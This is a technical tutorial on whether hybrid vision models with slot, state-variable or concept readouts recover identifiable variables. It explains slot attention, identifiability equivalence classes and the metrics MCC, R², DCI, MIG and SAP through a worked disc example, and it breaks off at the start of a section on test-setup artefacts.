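# Measuring whether hybrid models recover identifiable, inspectable variables

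## What a hybrid model is and what it means to recover a variable

A hybrid model is a pretrained neural network, called the backbone, with a structured readout on top. The backbone converts an image or video into a large array of numbers, called features, which work well for many tasks but which nobody can read directly. The readout converts these features into a much smaller set of units, each meant to stand for something a person could point to or name: an object in the scene, a physical quantity such as the height of a falling ball, or a concept such as "yellow beak". The backbone is usually frozen, so only the readout's weights change during training.

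If one number in the model tracks the height of the ball, a person can read it, notice when it is wrong, overwrite it and expect the model's prediction to change to match. But the unit the designer meant for the ball's height may track height mixed with brightness, and the vector meant for one cup may describe half the cup and a strip of table. An evaluator has to check what each unit holds, which requires a definition of when a unit holds the right variable.

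### Three kinds of structured readout

For scenes with several objects, the usual readout is a set of slots, which are interchangeable vectors each meant to describe one object. *Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) gives seven as a standard number of slots for everyday photographs. A slot does not necessarily correspond to a physical object. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which builds slots on a pretrained feature field, describes them as "object-centric components rather than guaranteed physical-instance segmentations".

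State variables suit systems that change over time. The readout is a short vector, and each coordinate should track one quantity of the system from frame to frame. For example, in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) train a small map from a frozen video model's features to the state of a simulated physical system.

Named concept scores come from a line of work that Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, brought to modern neural networks. The model first predicts a list of concepts that people chose in advance, then makes its final prediction from those concept predictions alone. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives a compact version for a frozen backbone. A matrix $W_c$ turns the backbone's activations $a$ into one number per concept, a sigmoid squashes each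 number into a probability, and a second matrix $W_y$ with no constant term turns the probabilities into class scores:

$$c = \sigma(W_c\,a), \qquad \hat{y} = W_y\,c.$$

Every class score is then a weighted sum of concept scores, so a user can list what each concept contributed. The user can also replace a wrong concept score with the true value and recompute the model's answer.

The readouts differ in how much supervision they get during training. A classic concept layer trains on concept labels for every image, so each score is tied to a known concept from the start. Labelling is expensive, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points to "label-free" and "post-hoc" variants that do without it. State variables often get weaker supervision, such as the order of frames or a record of the controls applied to a robot. Slots usually get no labels, so their grouping has to come from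 the architecture and the training objective.

### How slot attention works

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the module that most current slot models use. The module takes a set of $N$ feature vectors, one for each small patch of the image, and outputs a set of $K$ slots. For example, a 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives $N = 196$.

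The module begins by drawing $K$ starting slots at random from a single Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread it learned in training. It then turns each slot into a query and each patch feature into a key, using learned linear maps into a common space of dimension $D$, and computes a score for every pair: $M_{ij}$, the dot product of key $i$ and query $j$ divided by $\sqrt{D}$. A high score means that patch $i$ fits slot $j$ well. Next comes a softmax, which converts scores into shares that sum to one, and the module takes it over the slots:

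$$\text{attn}_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}.$$

Suppose there are three slots and one patch scores 2, 0 and 0 against them. A softmax over the slots gives them shares of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Each patch's shares sum to 1, so one slot's share can grow only if the other slots' combined share shrinks. The literature describes this as slots competing. Attention layers usually apply the softmax over the patches instead, which would let all three slots attend mostly to the same conspicuous patch and leave other patches with little attention from any slot.

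Another learned linear map transforms the patches, and each slot then receives a weighted average of those assigned to it. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that merges an old state with new input, combines this average with the slot's previous value, and an optional further layer refines the result. All slots share weights in these steps. The module repeats the cycle, and Locatello and colleagues used three rounds. They compare the procedure to soft k-means clustering, with slots as cluster centres but a learned similarity measure and update rule.

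Shuffling the module's starting slots shuffles its output slots in the same way and changes nothing else. Because the starting slots are random, the third output slot may describe a mug in one run and the background in the next. Seven slots have 5,040 possible orders, and none is the correct one. This affects every later measurement, because an evaluator has to work out which object each slot describes in a given image before checking what the slot contains.

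### From pixels to pretrained features

In the original unsupervised setup, slot attention is trained to reduce the pixel error of an image that a decoder rebuilds from the slots. This works on simple synthetic scenes, where objects mostly differ in colour, but Seitzer and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, found that it breaks down beyond them. On rendered scenes with about a thousand realistic scanned objects, pixel-trained slot attention found objects about as well as a baseline that cuts the image into regular blocks. They hypothesise that a model can reduce pixel error quickly by getting colour statistics right, so training does little to make slots follow objects.

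Their alternative, DINOSAUR, keeps slot attention and changes what the decoder must rebuild. The backbone is DINO, a vision transformer that learned from ImageNet pictures without labels. Its patch features vary little within an object, so one slot can account for an object's patches cheaply. DINOSAUR passes the frozen features $h$ through slot attention, decodes the slots into a reconstruction $y$, and minimises

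$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - h \rVert^2.$$

In the simpler of its two decoders, each slot $k$ produces a prediction $\hat{y}_k$ for all the patches and a map of where the slot is active. A softmax across slots turns these maps into masks $m_k$, and the final reconstruction is the sum of the predictions weighted by the masks. Most researchers later inspect these masks, which are a by-product of decoding. The other decoder, a transformer, reconstructs the patches one after another from all slots jointly.

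Seitzer and colleagues also tried training the vision transformer further together with the slots, but the slots stopped focusing on objects. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for freezing the transformer because, when the same features serve as both the input and the target, the clustering collapses unless those features stay fixed. *A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations* (2026) still uses this recipe, applying slot attention to frozen features from DINOv2, DINO's successor, with feature reconstruction as the loss.

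Nothing in that loss mentions objects, positions or colours. It rewards any set of slots from which the decoder can rebuild the features.

### Factors, codes and identifiability

A ground-truth factor is a quantity known to have been used to generate the test data. In a set of computer-drawn images, each with a single grey disc, the factors might be the disc's horizontal position $p$ and its brightness $b$. A code is one coordinate of the learned representation. A process $g$ turns factors into an image, and the model $f$ turns the image into codes. The composite $h = f \circ g$ maps the true factors to codes, and a claim that the model recovers the factors is a claim about the form of this map.

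The list of factors is partly the evaluator's choice. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) gives the example of an electrical circuit whose factors are temperature, resistance, current and voltage. An engineer can measure all four separately, but resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two can vary freely. A model that recovers temperature and current therefore has enough information to work out the other two. Whether it has recovered "the variables" depends on which level of description the evaluator wanted.

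Identifiability means that the true factors can be recovered uniquely, up to a stated set of harmless changes. The idea comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) use a simulated coin to show how this can fail. A program draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings.

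Strict uniqueness is usually too strong a requirement. Few people would object to a code that equals twice the disc's position, for example. The stated set of harmless changes is called the equivalence class, and Joshi and colleagues list three standard classes. In the formulas, $z$ is the vector of true factors.

| Equivalence class | Allowed form of $h$ | Codes for a disc with position $p$ and brightness $b$ |
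|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | $h(z) = PDz$, with $P$ a reordering and $D$ a diagonal matrix of non-zero scales | $(3b,\; -2p)$ |
| Separate invertible functions | $h(z) = (h_1(z_{\pi(1)}), \dots, h_d(z_{\pi(d)}))$, with $\pi$ a reordering and each $h_j$ smooth and invertible | $(b^3,\; \tanh p)$ |
| Invertible linear mixing | $h(z) = Az + t$, with $A$ an invertible matrix and $t$ a constant shift | $(p + b,\; p - b)$ |

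Permutation and rescaling is the strictest of the three and a special case of the other two. Each factor has its own code, which varies linearly with it, and only the order, sign and units of the codes are undetermined.

When each code is a separate invertible function of one factor, its scale can be nonlinear. If the code for the disc's position $p$ is $\tanh p$, moving the disc from 0 to 1 changes the code by 0.76, but moving it from 2 to 3 changes the code by only 0.03. A person can still read the position from the code with a calibration curve, but equal changes in the code no longer correspond to equal changes in position.

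Linear mixing also loses no information, since half the sum of the two codes gives $p$ and half their difference gives $b$, but each code no longer corresponds to a single factor. Suppose a disc has $p = 2$ and $b = 1$, so that the codes are 3 and 1. Someone who believes that the first code is position, and raises it from 3 to 5, gets a disc with $p = 3$ and $b = 2$, which has moved but also become brighter. This class may be harmless for uses such as training another predictor on the codes, but it usually causes problems for inspection and editing, so a claim that a model "identifies" its factors means little unless it specifies the class.

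### Recovering whole objects

Slots need a definition of their own, because an object has several properties and a slot holds several codes. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, treat each true object as a group of factors $z_k$, for instance its position, size and colour together. A model slot-identifies the scene if every true object $k$ has exactly one inferred slot $j$, with

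$$\hat{z}_j = h_k(z_k)$$

for some smooth invertible function $h_k$. Slot identifiability is thus recovery up to a reordering of the slots and an invertible function within each slot.

Suppose there are two discs, with factors $(p_1, b_1)$ and $(p_2, b_2)$. Slots holding $(p_2 + b_2,\; p_2 - b_2)$ and $(p_1^3,\; b_1)$ satisfy the definition. Slots holding $(p_1, b_2)$ and $(p_2, b_1)$ do not, because each slot describes both discs, even though every code is a clean copy of one factor. The definition rules out mixing different objects in a slot, but it allows any invertible function to mix the properties of a single object.

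### Why low reconstruction error does not show recovery

A model can rebuild its input from a few codes without having found the variables behind the input. Suppose an encoder $e$ and a decoder $d$ reconstruct every image perfectly, so that $d(e(x)) = x$. If we apply any invertible function $h$ after the encoder and undo it before the decoder, the new pair also reconstructs every image perfectly, but it can use entirely different codes. Both pairs have the same reconstruction error, even though one may have the disc's position in its first code while the other mixes position and brightness in all of its codes.

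Requiring the codes to be statistically independent is not enough to identify the true factors when those factors are Gaussian, even if position and brightness vary independently in the training images. If position $p$ and brightness $b$ are independent standard Gaussians, then so are $(p+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p-b)/\sqrt{2}$, and nothing in the data favors one pair over the other.

Other distributions do not help once the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction that Darmois published in 1952. It starts with any two observed quantities, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and defines a new variable as the percentile of $x_2$ among all cases that share the same value of $x_1$. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $x_1$, so the new variable is independent of $x_1$. Together, $x_1$ and the new variable still determine the data. But the choice of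 $x_1$ was arbitrary, and it could have been any smooth scrambling of the original quantities. Hyvärinen and Pajunen slightly generalised the construction in 1999, and *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) draws the "absurd" conclusion that, judging by independence alone, any observed variable could be one of the hidden sources.

In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) proved a version of the result that applies directly to learned codes. For any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps make every new code depend on every old factor without changing the distribution of the codes. A method trained only on images therefore cannot distinguish the original factors from the mixed ones. They also trained more than 14,000 models on eight data sets, using six methods meant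 to separate factors. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the good models could not be identified without ground-truth labels. The second finding is the bigger problem in practice, because the training loss does not show which runs succeeded.

The theorem does not make recovery impossible, because it covers arbitrary generating processes and real ones may be more constrained. But a unique solution has to come from added assumptions, which researchers should state and check. Hyvärinen and colleagues review several that suffice. If the factors have their own patterns over time, or if their distributions shift between known segments of a recording, each lag or segment adds independence conditions that a solution that mixes the factors would also have to meet. With enough of these conditions, only the true factors remain, up to a function of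 each one and a reordering. Another option is to limit how the factors can mix in the data.

Brady and colleagues take this other route for objects. Their theorem does not require objects to be independent, so it still applies if cups appear mostly near saucers. It assumes that each pixel depends on at most one object and that no object splits into parts that share no information. Under those assumptions, a model slot-identifies the scene if it loses no information and its decoder assigns each pixel to one slot. In their tests on existing image models, those that came closer to meeting these two requirements also recovered the true slots better.

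It is doubtful how far the theorem applies to a hybrid model like DINOSAUR. The theorem requires each reconstructed element to belong to one object. DINOSAUR's decoder reconstructs transformer features, and attention layers let every patch feature depend on the whole image, so this condition can fail even before the readout. Shadows, reflections and transparent objects can make the condition hard to meet even when a model reconstructs pixels.

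Low reconstruction error is some evidence that the codes kept most of what was in the target. But the error is an average, so it can stay low even when a model reconstructs a small object poorly. An object that covers two of 196 patches accounts for about one per cent of the terms in DINOSAUR's loss, so a model can blur it badly with little increase in the loss.

### Four different claims

"The model has recovered the variable" can mean at least four things, and they call for different tests.

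In the weakest sense, a representation recovers a factor if some predictor could work out the factor from it. This can fail because a frozen backbone has discarded the factor, in which case no readout can bring it back, or because the readout discards it. Dey and colleagues tested how well a predictor could identify an object's category from slots and from DINOv2 features averaged over the same slot masks. For FT-DINO, a DINOSAUR variant with a fine-tuned encoder, the predictor was right 49% of the time using the slots and 61% using the averages. Differences in segmentation cannot explain the gap because the masks were identical, but the fine-tuning may account for part of it. For DINOSAUR itself, accuracy was 63% with both.

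A stronger claim is that the code separates the variables, up to a stated equivalence class. The codes $p + b$ and $p - b$ contain all the information about the disc, but each mixes $p$ with $b$. Identifiability theory addresses this claim of separation, which reconstruction error cannot settle.

A further claim is that a person can read the variable, which separation does not guarantee. A set of slots may meet Brady and colleagues' definition, with one object per slot, while the numbers inside each slot are an invertible mixture of the object's properties that no one can interpret without training another predictor. Even when a single code represents one variable cleanly, someone has to establish what it tracks and on what scale.

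The last claim is that the model uses the variable, so that changing it changes the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, insist that interpretability research in general distinguish between whether a concept can be decoded and what effect altering it has. A probe, meaning a small predictor trained to read a concept from a representation, measures the former, while only an intervention can estimate the latter. Koh and colleagues describe an architecture that predicts concepts and then feeds both the concepts and the original input to the final classifier. The concept scores in such a model can be accurate and legible, but the classifier can also use the input directly, so a person who corrects a concept cannot be sure that the correction will change the answer.

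A model can also use a variable without separating it from others. A classifier can respond to the disc's position through the mixed codes $p + b$ and $p - b$ as easily as through a code for position alone. Even in a concept layer with no side channel, the concept scores may carry extra information that helps the final prediction, a problem known as leakage. Editing the score for "yellow beak" would then change the answer partly for reasons unrelated to beaks.

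## Scoring single variables against known factors

To score a readout against the true variables, an evaluator needs test data labeled with their values. These data usually come from simulation, where a program picks a value for each variable, renders an image or video from those values, and stores them with it.

### Test data with known factors

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) scored several representations on MPI3D-Real, a set of photographs of a robotic arm holding an object. Seven factors vary between photographs: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera's height, the background colour and two rotations of the arm. The set has roughly one photograph for each of the 1,036,800 possible combinations, so knowing one factor does not help predict the others. According to Joshi and colleagues, independent factors are standard in test sets of this kind, although many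 identifiability theorems do not require them.

Newer test sets have richer scenes. For *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built 24 scenes of people in rooms, physical processes, robots handling objects and city traffic. For each scene, they first write down a causal graph, which lists the variables and shows how they affect each other. A program then samples some of the variables, such as a ball's mass and starting position, computes others from physical laws, and passes them all to a rendering engine. Each scene has between 3 and 129 variables. Researchers can reconfigure the simulator, for example to produce one data set that meets the assumptions of an identifiability theorem and another that breaks one of them.

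Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated scenes have hand-designed causal structures and lack natural noise, such as variation between sensors. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) shows that noise can make a large difference. The system is a real tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The five factors are the settings for the lamp's red, green and blue levels and for the angles of the two filters. One of the methods tested learns from groups of images in which the experimenters shifted one setting at a time. Its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a score from 0 to 1 explained below, was 0.285 on the real photographs. It scored 0.891 on noise-free images of the tunnel, which a small neural network had been trained to generate from the same five settings.

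The photographs did contain the necessary information, because a simple supervised model could recover all five settings from them. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the process that turns factors into images. They also warn that a method that fails on their simple apparatus will probably fail on harder systems, but one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere. A method that scores well on simulated scenes may also fail elsewhere, since those scenes have even less in common with real applications.

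The electrical circuit example showed that more than one list of factors can be correct. Estermann and Wattenhofer (2023), in *DAVA*, point out that scores based on one list are unfairly low for a model that has learned another. A program might store an object's colour as hue, saturation and brightness, while the model's codes hold its red, green and blue levels. Scores that measure whether each factor has its own code would then be low, even though the codes describe colour perfectly well. Before treating a low score as a failure, an evaluator should check whether the codes match another reasonable list.

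### From images to a table of codes and factors

The evaluator runs the model on images held out from training and records two tables, one with the $d$ true factors of each image and the other with the model's $m$ codes. If the score needs probes, the evaluator splits these images into fitting and test sets, because a probe can memorise the examples it was fitted on. Locatello and colleagues fitted probes on 10,000 images and tested them on 5,000 others, while Joshi and colleagues used an 80/20 split of 1,000 samples. If a probe has settings to tune, such as the depth of a decision tree, the evaluator needs a third set of images to choose them.

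A correlation requires numbers, but assigning 1, 2 and 3 to categories such as "news", "science" and "fantasy" would impose an order that does not exist. The usual solution is to turn each category into its own yes-or-no variable, or to use a classifier as the probe and measure its accuracy.

Most scores then take two steps to compute, which Locatello and colleagues separate explicitly. The evaluator first builds a table with a row for each code and a column for each factor, where each entry measures how strongly the two are related. The entry may be a correlation, the amount of information they share, or the weight a probe gives the code when it predicts the factor. The evaluator then condenses the table into one number.

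One small example will do for all the scores. Suppose that images of a disc have three factors: its size $z_1$, its position $z_2$ and its brightness $z_3$. They are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The model has three codes:

$$c_1 = z_1, \qquad c_2 = 0.8\,z_2 + 0.6\,z_3, \qquad c_3 = 0.6\,z_2 + 0.8\,z_3.$$

The code for size is perfect, but the other two mix position with brightness. Each code also has variance 1, so its correlations with the factors are simply the coefficients:

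| | Size $z_1$ | Position $z_2$ | Brightness $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code $c_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code $c_2$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Code $c_3$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

### MCC: the best one-to-one match

The mean correlation coefficient pairs each factor with a different code, choosing the pairs that make the total correlation as large as possible, and averages the result:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \left|\,\text{corr}\big(z_j,\, c_{\pi(j)}\big)\right|.$$

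Here $\pi$ assigns a code to every factor. Because of the absolute value, a code that falls as its factor rises counts as much as one that rises with it. Three factors have only six possible assignments, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so software uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best assignment without trying them all.

In the example, the best match pairs every factor with the code in the same position, and the MCC is $(1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 \approx 0.87$. Swapping codes 2 and 3 in the match would lower the average to 0.73.

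Ordinary MCC uses Pearson correlation, which reaches 1 only if the code is a linear function of the factor, so it tests for the strictest equivalence class, permutation and rescaling. Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank before correlating, so it equals 1 whenever the code always rises or always falls with the factor. Every smooth invertible function of a single factor meets this condition, so Spearman MCC also suits the class in which each factor is recovered up to its own invertible function.

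Computing both the Pearson and Spearman correlations is useful. If a factor $z$ is a standard Gaussian and its code is $z^3$, the Spearman correlation is 1 but the Pearson correlation is only about 0.77. A gap like this suggests the code follows the right factor on a nonlinear scale. When both correlations are low, it is more likely that the code mixes several factors or has lost information about this one.

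Papers compute MCC differently, so their scores may not be comparable. When there are more codes than factors, Chen and colleagues keep only the $d$ codes that match best. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines MCC as the average of each concept's highest correlation with any feature, even if several concepts match the same feature. A single code equal to $z_2 + z_3$ can then count for both position and brightness.

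### R²: what a probe can predict from all the codes

For R² the evaluator skips the table and gives a probe $f_j$ all the codes at once. The score is the share of the factor's variance that the probe predicts correctly on held-out images:

$$R^2_j = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}\big(z_j - f_j(c)\big)}{\text{Var}(z_j)}.$$

Papers usually report the score averaged over factors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the factor's mean. On held-out data, the score can be negative.

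In the example, a linear probe can undo the mixing exactly:

$$z_2 = \frac{0.8\,c_2 - 0.6\,c_3}{0.28} \approx 2.86\,c_2 - 2.14\,c_3.$$

A similar formula gives $z_3$, and $z_1$ is already a code, so the linear R² is 1 for all three factors.

The choice of probe determines the equivalence class. A linear probe gives a perfect score to any invertible linear mixing of the factors, so its R² cannot distinguish a model with one clean code per factor from one that mixes all the factors in every code. A flexible nonlinear probe is more lenient because it can also reverse curved scales and nonlinear mixing. For the code $z^3$ above, the linear R² is 0.6, while a good nonlinear probe would reach 1. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported R² unless the paper names the probe.

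R² also suits claims about groups of factors. Some theorems guarantee only that a block of codes holds the same information as a block of factors, without separating the factors inside it. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses MCC for the experiment on single factors and R² for the experiment in which the theory covers only the group.

### DCI: how the probe spreads its weight

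Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed three scores in 2018 based on how much a probe relies on each code. They fit a probe to predict each factor, as for R², then compute an importance $w_{ij}$ of code $i$ for predicting factor $j$. Importances are nonnegative and sum to 1 for each factor. For a linear probe, they can be the absolute weights divided by their total. Random forests and boosted trees have their own importance measures.

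Disentanglement (D) is high if each code matters for only one factor. The evaluator rescales each row of the table to sum to 1, which gives shares $p_{ij}$, and measures how spread out they are using entropy, a quantity that is 0 when one factor has the whole share and largest when all factors have equal shares:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} p_{ij} \log_d p_{ij}, \qquad D = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i D_i, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{ij}.$$

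The logarithm has base $d$ so that $D_i$ ranges from 0 to 1. The weight $\rho_i$ reduces the influence of codes that the probes rarely use.

Completeness (C) is the same calculation down the columns, with logarithms to base $m$. It is high if each factor depends on a single code. Informativeness (I) is 1 minus the probe's average prediction error, so it equals R² if the error is a suitably scaled squared error.

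In the example, the linear probe for position gives the weights 2.86 and 2.14 to codes 2 and 3, once the signs are gone. Their shares are 4/7 and 3/7, or about 0.57 and 0.43. The probe for brightness has the same shares the other way round. Code 1 matters only for size, so $D_1 = 1$. For code 2,

$$D_2 = 1 + 0.57\log_3 0.57 + 0.43\log_3 0.43 \approx 0.38,$$

and $D_3$ is the same. The three codes have equal weight, so $D \approx (1 + 0.38 + 0.38)/3 \approx 0.59$. The table is symmetric, so completeness is also 0.59, and informativeness is 1.

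Disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) often differ in real models. Mueller and colleagues scored sparse autoencoders on two frozen language models. These autoencoders expand a network's activations into a long list of features that are mostly zero. Every test sentence had labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Disentanglement was high because most features responded to one concept, but completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features. A probe generally needed about ten features before its accuracy stopped improving. This spread helps explain why MCC was also low.

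DCI scores depend on the probe. When Eastwood and colleagues treated the raw pixels of MPI3D-Real as codes, disentanglement was 0.22 with a neural-network probe but 0.84 with a random forest. A single pixel doesn't represent an object's shape, so the higher score reflects how random forests distribute importance more than it reflects the representation. DCI scores are comparable only between models tested with the same probe and importance measure.

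### Explicitness and what the scores imply together

Informativeness shows whether a sufficiently powerful probe can find a factor, but not how powerful the probe has to be. Eastwood and colleagues added explicitness (E) to measure this. They fit a series of probes of increasing capacity, for example random forests whose trees can be 1 to 32 levels deep, and plot the error of each on test data. The area between this curve and its lowest point shows how much error remains while the probe is still too simple:

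$$E = 1 - \frac{\text{area between the curve and its lowest error}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell^b - \ell^*)}.$$

Here $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_T$ are the smallest and largest capacities, $\ell^b$ is the error of a baseline guess and $\ell^*$ is the best possible error. Suppose probes of capacity 1, 2 and 3 have errors of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and guessing the average has an error of 1. The area is $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3$ and the denominator is 1, so $E = 0.7$. If the simplest probe has the lowest error, $E = 1$, as in the disc example when the simplest probe is linear.

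The "S" in DCI-ES stands for size, the number of factors divided by the number of codes. Reporting size is useful because longer representations tend to have higher informativeness and explicitness. An autoencoder with 5 codes had an informativeness of 0.75 on MPI3D-Real, compared with 0.99 for one with 10 codes.

Eastwood and colleagues proved which combinations of perfect scores correspond to which equivalence class, provided that the simplest probe is linear:

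| Scores equal to 1 | What the codes recover | Does the disc example qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| D, C, I and E | Each factor, up to order and sign, if all variables have variance 1 | No |
| D, C and I | Each factor, up to order and a separate invertible function | No |
| I and E | The factors, up to an invertible linear mixing | Yes |

If there are as many codes as factors and D and C are both 1, codes and factors correspond one to one. If I is also 1, the codes contain all the information about the factors. If a linear probe is enough to recover the factors, the relation is also linear, which is why the top two rows differ in E. When D and C are low but I and E are 1, all the information is present and easy to extract, but the factors are mixed across the codes.

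The results that involve D and C also require that a code have zero importance only when the probe does not use it. Some popular importance measures do not guarantee this. SAGE, which Eastwood and colleagues used for neural-network probes, averages a code's contribution over many images, so a code that helps on some images and hurts on others could receive zero importance.

Real scores are never exactly 1, so the table helps with diagnosis but does not prove anything. Mueller and colleagues use it this way when they conclude that their autoencoders recover concepts up to a linear transformation but not up to order and sign. Their feature lists are far longer than their list of concepts, so the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold, but the pattern of scores still shows that the concepts were present and split across features.

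A pretrained backbone without a readout shows a similar pattern. Eastwood and colleagues scored the 512 features of a ResNet18, an image network trained on ImageNet. With a neural-network probe on MPI3D-Real, informativeness was 0.99 and explicitness 0.82, but disentanglement was only 0.16 and completeness 0.10. The probe could recover almost all the information about the seven factors, but hardly any feature was specific to one factor. A high informativeness score for a hybrid model on such a backbone is therefore little evidence of what the readout contributes, because the backbone's features already contain the information. An evaluator should score those features first and check how much the readout raises disentanglement and completeness.

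Separation is not necessarily the right goal for every purpose. Eastwood and colleagues compared 30 representations on 14 prediction tasks built from the factors. With linear predictors, explicitness had a 0.96 correlation with performance, while disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly.

### Gap scores: MIG and SAP

Two older scores compare only the best and second-best codes for each factor. The mutual information gap (MIG) fills the table with mutual information $I(c_i; z_j)$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and divides the gap by the factor's own entropy $H$:

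$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{I(c_{i^*}; z_j) - \max_{i \neq i^*} I(c_i; z_j)}{H(z_j)},$$

where $i^*$ is the code that shares most information with factor $j$. Locatello and colleagues estimated these quantities by sorting the values of each code into 20 bins, using 10,000 images. Separated attribute predictability (SAP) takes the gap between the R² values of single codes, or between classification accuracies when factors are categories. In the disc example the gap is 1 for size and $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$ for each of the other factors, so SAP is 0.52.

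MIG and SAP are closer to measures of completeness than of disentanglement, because they check whether a single code represents a factor, not whether that code represents only that factor. In *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) tested the scores on codes constructed with known defects. When one code held two factors, MIG was still 0.82 and SAP 0.88, while DCI disentanglement was 0.57. When two codes shared one factor, with no other defect, MIG fell to 0.49 and SAP to 0.45, while DCI disentanglement was 1.

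A low mutual information gap (MIG) may reflect a harmless choice of format. Estermann and Wattenhofer give the example of a model that stores an object's orientation as a sine and a cosine. Its MIG is low because two codes carry the orientation, but its DCI disentanglement can still be perfect.

The gap also ignores every code ranked below second, so it is zero whether two codes or five share a factor equally. Julka and colleagues gradually mixed six clean codes with their neighbours and found that MIG and SAP reached zero while the mixing was still partial. The DCI scores declined more steadily.

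These differences can reverse a ranking. Locatello and colleagues show two models whose codes look about equally well separated when a person varies them one at a time and inspects the resulting images. The model with the higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33) had the lower DCI disentanglement score (0.77 versus 0.94).

### Why three scores disagree about the same codes

For the disc, MCC is 0.87, linear R² is 1 and DCI disentanglement is 0.59. All three scores are calculated correctly, and each is useful for a different practical question.

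MCC accurately measures how well single codes track factors when read one at a time. Code 2 alone captures 64% of the variance in position, which is the square of 0.8, and the rest of its own variation comes from brightness. An MCC of 0.87 sounds better than this, partly because the average includes the perfect code for size. The scale is also compressed. If codes 2 and 3 mixed position and brightness in equal parts, as $(z_2 + z_3)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_2 - z_3)/\sqrt{2}$ do, MCC would still be 0.80.

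R² correctly indicates that the codes have lost no information. Anyone with labelled examples can fit the formula for $z_2$ and recover the position exactly. However, the formula depends on the difference between codes 2 and 3, which have a correlation of 0.96, so it is sensitive to noise. If each code also contained independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best linear probe would explain only about 90% of the variance in position, compared with 99% for a code that contained only position and the same noise.

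DCI disentanglement correctly shows how far the codes are from each representing a separate factor. Code 2 scores 0.38, and a code that represented two of the three factors exactly equally would score 0.37. To recover either factor, the probe has to give both codes weights of almost equal size, even though code 2's correlations of 0.8 with position and 0.6 with brightness make it look mostly like position. In a model that faithfully turns codes back into images, the same weights give the effect of an edit. Raising code 2 by 1 while holding code 3 fixed would change the position by 2.86 and the brightness by −2.14.

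All these figures are averages, so they also depend on how many easy factors the test includes. Suppose the disc had seven more factors, each with a perfect code of its own. Codes 2 and 3 would be as mixed as before, but MCC would rise to 0.96 and disentanglement to 0.94. The table of codes and factors would still show the mixing, which is a good reason to publish it next to the average.

### Which scores researchers report

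Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers published at major machine-learning venues between 2020 and 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, the field behind much of identifiability theory. MCC was the main metric in 25 of them, R² in 9 and DCI in 2. None used MIG. At least 26 papers relied on none of these three scores, and several of those reported only the training objective's value or a qualitative assessment.

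This is partly because the review searched for two particular phrases, and researchers who describe their goal as "disentanglement" tend to use other scores. The large study by Locatello and colleagues included DCI, MIG and SAP but not MCC.

Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement all reliable if the factors are independent and there are as many codes as factors, although each can mislead in other settings. Even then, the metric has to measure what the method is claimed to recover. On three of the image scenes in CausalVerse, a contrastive learning method averaged 0.97 on R² and 0.43 on MCC. Chen and colleagues explain that the method aims to recover factors as a group, not one by one. It did very well at that, but a reader who saw only the MCC would think it had failed.

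## Checking that a high score is not produced by the test setup

Even a metric that suits the claim can give a high score to a poor readout. This can happen when factors are correlated in the test images, when the list of factors contains redundant entries, or when there are so many codes and so few images that some codes match a factor by luck. Joshi and colleagues measured how much each condition distorts the common scores.

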